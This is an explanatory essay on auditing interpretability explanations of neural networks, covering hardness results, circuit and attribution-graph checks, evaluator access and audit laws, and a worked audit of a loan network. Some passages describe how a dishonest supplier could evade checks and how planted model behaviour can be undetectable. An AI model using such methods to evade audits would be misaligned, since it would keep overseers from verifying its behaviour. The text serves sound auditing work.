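A problem that is easy for one perceptron can become hard when a second perceptron is used to detect which inputs are realistic. Suppose a lender gives 3, 5, 6 and 9 points for four features and approves anyone with at least 16. The detector accepts only applicants with at most 16 points, so a realistic applicant gets a loan only with exactly 16. To confirm that no realistic applicant is approved, the auditor must show that no selection from 3, 5, 6 and 9 adds up to 16. That is easy for four numbers, but for many large numbers it is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Amir and colleagues use a version of this problem to prove that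 finding the fewest features whose change alters a decision is NP-complete for such a pair of perceptrons, although it takes polynomial time for the lender's perceptron alone.

These results depend on how complicated the detector is. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the computation need not get harder if simple rules describe the permitted inputs. Horn clauses are one suitable kind of rule. Each draws at most one conclusion from its conditions, as in "anyone with a mortgage and a job has an income". With a decision tree, the auditor can quickly test, for each leaf that gives a different output, whether the rules permit any input to reach it. Realistic photographs or texts have no such description. Amir and colleagues stress that even obtaining a good detector is difficult, and suggest studying approximate ones, which may be easier to reason about.

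A detector that answers yes or no also ignores how common each input is. A fixed dataset reflects how common inputs are, and it makes the supplier's search easier for claims about average agreement. For such claims on a fixed dataset, Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a polynomial-time method can find a set of features whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, including for neural networks. However, the claim is weaker because it doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset.

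Restricting the inputs can also make it harder to find the smallest set of features that determines every decision. The loan network needs all three of its features if all eight kinds of applicant can occur. If every realistic applicant has either both savings and a guarantor or neither, income and savings are enough, and so are income and a guarantor. Simas proves that deciding whether k features are enough is coNP-complete if all combinations can occur, because there is only one smallest set. If some combinations cannot occur, there may be several candidates, and the problem becomes Σ2p-complete.

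The digit tree shows how much the choice of inputs can affect the answer. Eleven of its 16 blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but it takes 15 to do so on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Some of those possible inputs are implausible as handwriting, so neither number is necessarily right for realistic digits. If the realistic digits include the held-out ones, the right number is between 11 and 15, but finding it would require a separate check, and nobody has defined which inputs count as realistic.

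### Ordinary networks and chosen ones

Whether worst cases matter also depends on where the network and its explanation came from. If the network comes from ordinary training and nobody involved cares whether the check succeeds, there is no particular reason to expect a worst case. The best predictor of success is then how well verification programs have done on similar networks and claims. A worst-case theorem adds only that past success doesn't guarantee the next check will succeed.

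This reasoning fails if someone with an interest in the outcome chose the instance. A program that settles 95% of queries on ordinary networks may settle none of those a dishonest developer submits, because the developer can run the same program first and submit only what it can't settle. A tool such as Relusplitter can help with this. The developer may also have chosen the circuit, the ablation or the domain. For example, a developer who provides the detector that decides which inputs count as realistic could make a false claim true by having it reject the counterexamples.

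Worst-case results are more relevant here, but they don't show that a dishonest supplier will succeed. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for a coNP-complete check fails on some instances, but this doesn't mean anyone can produce such instances on demand. Cryptography rests on the stronger assumption that people can generate hard problems quickly. Under assumptions of this kind, some behaviour planted in a model can be provably infeasible to detect.

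Many cases fall between these two, because a selection process can favour explanations that pass a check even when nobody intends to deceive. An automated tool may try thousands of circuits and keep those that pass the auditor's test, or a developer may keep adjusting a model until its explanations pass. Both processes favour true explanations, but also false ones whose errors the test misses. The more the process is optimised against a particular test, the less we can infer about the resulting explanations from the test's record on ordinary networks.

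Selection can also make networks easier to check. Developers already train some image classifiers so that their robustness can be proved, and the crosscoder trained with a penalty on overlapping features was easier to summarise than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which don't establish how hard it is to check networks designed to be checked.

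## What can an auditor do with an explanation from someone else?

The checks an auditor has to make depend on whether the explanation came from researchers, an automated tool or the model's developer. These sources can overlap. For example, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe an automated tool, and they are researchers at Anthropic, which develops the models they explain.

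### Researchers

Researchers who publish a circuit usually have no motive to mislead anyone. Many study models with public weights, such as GPT-2 small, so an auditor can repeat the whole experiment. But the researchers chose the dataset, the ablation and the metric, and other choices might have given a different result.

Suppose the researchers who found a circuit could have tested it with three datasets, three ablations, two kinds of component (attention heads or edges) and two ways of averaging. That makes 36 possible versions of the test, and their paper reports one. An auditor who repeats that version will probably get the same score, but won't learn whether the score depends on these choices. Miller and colleagues found that it can depend on them heavily for the IOI circuit. Running all 36 versions takes 36 times as much computation, which is practical for a small model. If the circuit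 does well in only four versions, the auditor should limit the finding to those four.

The metric can also hide errors. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the part of a model that best approximates its full output at a given size, and found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most likely tokens. A circuit could therefore pass a test that looks only at those tokens and still give the wrong probabilities for the others. This hardly matters for a claim about which name completes a sentence, but it matters a lot for a claim that the model almost never gives dangerous instructions, because that claim is about unlikely outputs.

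Researchers also choose which behaviours to write about. Ameisen and colleagues' method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one position and not another, so they concentrated on behaviours where this isn't the main issue. They report many other cases in which this gap made their explanations "essentially useless". Someone who read only the successful examples would overestimate the method, so an auditor should ask how many cases the researchers tried.

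*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes between how well an explanation fits the data its makers had and how well it predicts data they had not seen. The new data can come from the same source as the old, or from a deliberate search for cases where the explanation fails. Researchers can run both kinds of test themselves, but an auditor's tests are more convincing because the researchers had no influence on the inputs.

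### Automated tools

When a tool tries thousands of circuits and returns the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high because it is partly due to luck. If 1,000 circuits each agree with the network on 90% of all inputs and their errors are independent, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will score 98% or more on a test of 100 inputs.

An auditor who receives hundreds of explanations from one tool can check a random sample of them. If 59 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the tool's explanations would fail the same check, but any particular explanation outside the sample may still be false.

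Ameisen and colleagues' tool produces attribution graphs, which are meant to show how a language model arrives at its next token for one particular text, the prompt. It works as follows:

1. A second network, the cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's perceptron layers. It has up to tens of millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each position in the text.
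2. The tool swaps the perceptron layers for these features. The result is the replacement model.
3. For a given prompt, the tool holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they have in the original model. It also adds a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce a perceptron layer's output.
4. The tool calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and removes those with little influence. The remaining features form the graph, together with "error nodes" that stand for the corrections.

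Ameisen and colleagues published several figures on how well this description agrees with the original model:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token in the replacement model and the original | The same for 50% of prompts |
| Output on the graph's own prompt, with the corrections | Identical |
| Completeness: how much of the input to important nodes does not come from error nodes | 0.80 in an example graph |
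| Replacement score: how much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through features alone | 0.61 in the same graph |
| One feature's influence on another, in the graph and when ablated in the original | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Effect of a change one layer later, in the corrected model and the original | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |

The 50% figure is for an 18-layer model and the largest transcoder trained on it. The test used only prompts where the original model predicts the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out uninteresting tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. But the two models disagree too often on the harder tokens for an auditor to treat the replacement model as a stand-in for the original.

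An auditor can't tell a good graph from a bad one by checking that the outputs match on a single input, because the corrections make up for whatever the features get wrong. Even a transcoder with random weights would match the original exactly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that identical outputs don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

Completeness depends on how much of the graph the supplier shows. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes has a completeness of 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes has 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes has 0.58. An auditor who receives the short, readable version needs to know that version's completeness score.

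The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they compare the effects of interventions, which the transcoder is not directly trained to match. A rank correlation of 0.72 means the graph is often, but not always, right about which effects are larger. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two effects and is 1 when the directions are the same. Ameisen and colleagues found that the differences between the two models build up over later layers, and that the sizes of the effects can be further off than their directions. An auditor should therefore trust a single step of a graph more than a chain through many layers.

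Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test by experiment. An auditor can pick some of its arrows at random, ablate the feature at the start of each arrow by intervening on the original model, and check whether the feature at the other end changes as the graph predicts. The auditor should pick the arrows after receiving the graph, so that the supplier can't present only the arrows that pass the test.

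A graph can pass such tests and still leave out the part of the computation that matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. When the model refuses a garbled request to write malware, almost all the graph's nodes on the garbled words are error nodes.

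An auditor also needs to check the names that people give to features. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but there was none. A feature labeled "say 'during'" therefore stands for something narrower than its name suggests.

### Developers

A developer may gain a lot from a passed check, and also controls the model, the access to it and often the test inputs.

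Ameisen and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for well-known names suppress them. They found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin". An outsider can ask the model about known and unknown names and see when it declines to answer. This tests the predicted behaviour, but a model with a different mechanism could behave the same way. To test the mechanism, someone has to ablate the features inside the model, which outsiders can do only if Anthropic lets them, because the weights are not public.

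Developers have begun to give some outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

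Even METR still has no access to customer data or the model's architecture, and both matter for checking an explanation. A circuit is a claim about parts of the architecture, so an evaluator who can't see the architecture would probably have to ask Anthropic's staff to run each ablation, and couldn't build the combined network that a verification program needs. Without customer data, an evaluator can't draw test inputs from real use of the model, so the measured failure rate applies to other texts.

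A developer who supplies the computing power for an audit can also limit how many tests the auditor runs, and fewer tests give a weaker guarantee. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website.

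The auditor also has to know that the explanation describes the model customers use. The developer can commit to a hash of the weights, a short string that in practice changes whenever anyone alters a weight. The auditor can then compare it with a hash of the deployed model's weights, but needs a trustworthy way to compute that hash on the machines that serve customers.

The audit duties that Illinois and California had adopted by late 2026 don't require anyone to check whether an explanation is faithful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Those rules do not mention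 interpretability. If a developer's framework relied on a circuit, the auditor would have to check whether the developer followed the framework, not whether the circuit is faithful. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a false explanation unless the developer gave it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In California, a bill summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and sets rules for their independence. A companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state designate expert verification organisations, but it defines an audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems and doesn't require developers to undergo one. The companies' own commitments are voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes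 that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

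### When the auditor sees only decisions and explanations

Many people who receive explanations have no access to the model. A rejected loan applicant, for example, gets a decision and perhaps a reason. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether a regulator or a group of applicants could pool such decisions and reasons to check whether the reasons are true.

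In their setting, an explanation for an input x is a region around x and a simple rule that should give the same answers as the model there. An example is "Applicants aged 30 to 40 with a monthly income of 2,000 to 3,000 get a loan". Its region is a box, and its rule gives the same answer for every input in the box. The local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a random input from the region. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ.

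The auditor receives n random inputs, each with the model's decision and an explanation, and can't choose further inputs. To test an explanation, the auditor therefore needs other inputs among the n that happen to lie in the region where the explanation applies. A region's local mass is the probability that a random input lies in it, and the locality of the explanations, λ, is the smallest local mass among all their regions.

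The probability that an applicant lies in the region an explanation covers falls quickly as the explanation gets more specific. Suppose each range in an explanation covers a tenth of all applicants, and the features are independent. With three features, one applicant in 1,000 lies in the region. With ten, it is one in 10 billion, so the auditor will almost certainly never see a second applicant there. Any explanation that gives the right answer for the one applicant then fits the data, even if the company made it up.

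Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method of analysis gets around this in general. Let ε be the larger of two permitted errors, one in the threshold and one in the estimated share. For any auditing method, almost any distribution of inputs and any small enough λ, there is a model with explanations of locality λ for which the method gives a wrong estimate with probability at least one third whenever

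n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of inputs the auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This holds even for explanations made of a box and a constant answer.

The difficult part of the proof is to show that auditors can't combine weak evidence from many regions. A single extra input in each of 1,000 regions isn't always enough. Suppose that in one case every explanation is wrong on 20% of its region, while in another case half the explanations are wrong on 40% and the rest are perfect. With γ = 30%, the right estimate is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second, yet in both cases an explanation is wrong on the extra input 20% of the time. Two extra inputs per region would separate these cases, because an explanation is wrong on both inputs 4% of the time in the first and 8% in the second. Bhattacharjee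 and von Luxburg construct harder cases, in which the inputs in a region give no information about the right estimate until there are on the order of 1/ε of them.

They also give a method that works if the regions are large enough. It splits the inputs into two groups and uses one group to test the explanations for the other. If both permitted errors are ε, it needs about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) inputs, apart from logarithmic factors, so the number of inputs again depends on 1/λ.

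In practice, λ can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. Suppose an explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies a linear rule within a ball. A large ball contains curved pieces of several spheres, which a flat boundary can't separate. So either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That fraction is about one input in 1.2 billion for 20 dimensions and about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ for 100.

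Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image classifiers to be just as local, because each one fits a single picture and gives little information about any other natural picture. They are more optimistic about explanations for tables with few features. Their framework doesn't cover the popular explanations based on Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features, because those explanations don't come with a clear region or rule.

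They conclude that the auditor must have more access to the model, but leave open what kind. For some explanations, permission to run the model on chosen inputs is enough. The auditor can then generate applicants inside the region instead of waiting for real ones. If the model's decisions match the rule for all of 299 randomly generated applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that the local loss is below 1%, however small λ is. The generated applicants have to resemble the real ones in that region, which is much easier to achieve for a few columns of a table than for photographs. An auditor with access to the weights can also use a verification program to try to prove that the rule holds everywhere in the region.

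A perfect match with the model is only a minimum requirement. An explanation whose region contains a single input has a local loss of zero but explains nothing. An explanation can also be true but misleading. For example, a lender that refuses everyone from one district could explain a refusal by a combination of income and debts that only people from that district have. This rule would match the model everywhere in its region but hide the real reason.

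### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a lender's network has 63 yes-or-no features. Three record whether the applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, and the other 60 record whether the applicant missed a payment in each of the past 60 months. The network has three inner units. Units A and B are from the earlier loan network. A is on if the applicant has an income and savings, and B is on if the applicant has an income and a guarantor. The new unit, C = ReLU(number of missed payments − 59), is 1 if the applicant missed all 60 payments and 0 otherwise. The network approves the applicant if the score A + B − 2C − 1 is 0 or more. The developer says that "units A and B explain the network's decisions".

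The auditor first asks the developer to complete the claim. They agree in writing on these terms:

- The circuit consists of A, B and the output unit.
- The domain is every combination of the 63 features.
- The ablation sets C to 0.
- The circuit must give the same decision as the network, without exceptions.
- The claim is about the network whose weights have a particular hash.

The developer adds that C was 0 for all 10,000 applicants in its records. Patching C with its average would therefore be the same test as zero ablation. Trying all of the about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ combinations would take about 290,000 years at a million comparisons per second.

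Next, the auditor draws test inputs. Once the developer has submitted the claim, the auditor picks 3,000 applications at random from all those that arrive in the following month. The auditor makes this selection because a developer could leave out awkward applicants. Suppose the circuit and the network agree on all 3,000. If the audit stopped here, the auditor could write:

> **The claim was not refuted in 3,000 tests.** We compared the circuit with the network on 3,000 applications, drawn at random from those received in March, after the developer had submitted its claim. Their decisions agreed every time. With 95% confidence, they differ for fewer than 0.1% of applications from this population. We have not shown that they agree for every applicant, and the result may not hold for other groups of applicants.

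The claim allows no exceptions, so the auditor also searches for a counterexample. The auditor can start with an applicant who has an income, savings and no missed payments, change one feature at a time, and keep any change that moves the two scores apart. This search fails because the scores stay identical until the applicant has missed all 60 payments, so the auditor can't tell whether any of the first 59 steps is in the right direction.

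An auditor with access to the weights can do better. The circuit leaves out only C, so the claim can fail only where C is not 0. The sum inside C starts at −59 and rises by 1 with each missed payment. The auditor therefore keeps adding missed payments, and after 60 steps the sum is 1. For this applicant the network's score is −2 and the circuit's is 0, so the network refuses and the circuit approves. The auditor can now write:

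> The developer claimed that the circuit gives the same decision as the network for every combination of features. This is false. The network refuses an applicant with an income, savings, no guarantor and 60 missed payments, but the circuit approves the same applicant. Anyone with the weights can confirm this by running the network and the circuit once each on that applicant's features.

The search was easy because C depends directly on the input features. In a deeper network, the sum inside a unit depends on many other units, and a step-by-step search can get stuck. If a search fails, the auditor should report how many inputs the search tried and how it chose them. These inputs aren't a random sample, so the auditor can't add them to the 3,000 to claim a lower failure rate.

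The agreed domain was every combination of features, so an applicant with an income, savings and 60 missed payments counts even if no real applicant fits that description. If the developer objects, they can submit a narrower claim, for example that the circuit matches the network for everyone who made at least one payment on time in the past 60 months.

The auditor can prove this version. Anyone in the new domain has missed at most 59 payments, so the sum inside C is at most 0 and C is 0. Setting C to 0 then changes nothing, and the circuit's score equals the network's. In a larger network, the auditor could ask a verification program to prove that the omitted units stay at 0, even if a proof about the whole network is out of reach. The finding would be:

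> The attached proof shows that, assuming exact arithmetic, the circuit gives the same score as the network for every applicant who made at least one payment on time in the past 60 months. It does not cover applicants who missed all 60 payments, for whom the developer's original claim is false.

The last sentence keeps the refuted claim on record. Without it, a developer could keep adding exceptions until the auditor ran out of counterexamples, and readers would see only the final version. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that their makers can't easily adjust them to accommodate each new failure. Its measure subtracts an explanation's complexity from how well it fits the data, so the small penalty for one exception becomes large when there are hundreds.

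If the auditor could only test the narrower claim on samples, it would need new applications, because the developer might have seen the 3,000 from March before rewriting the claim.
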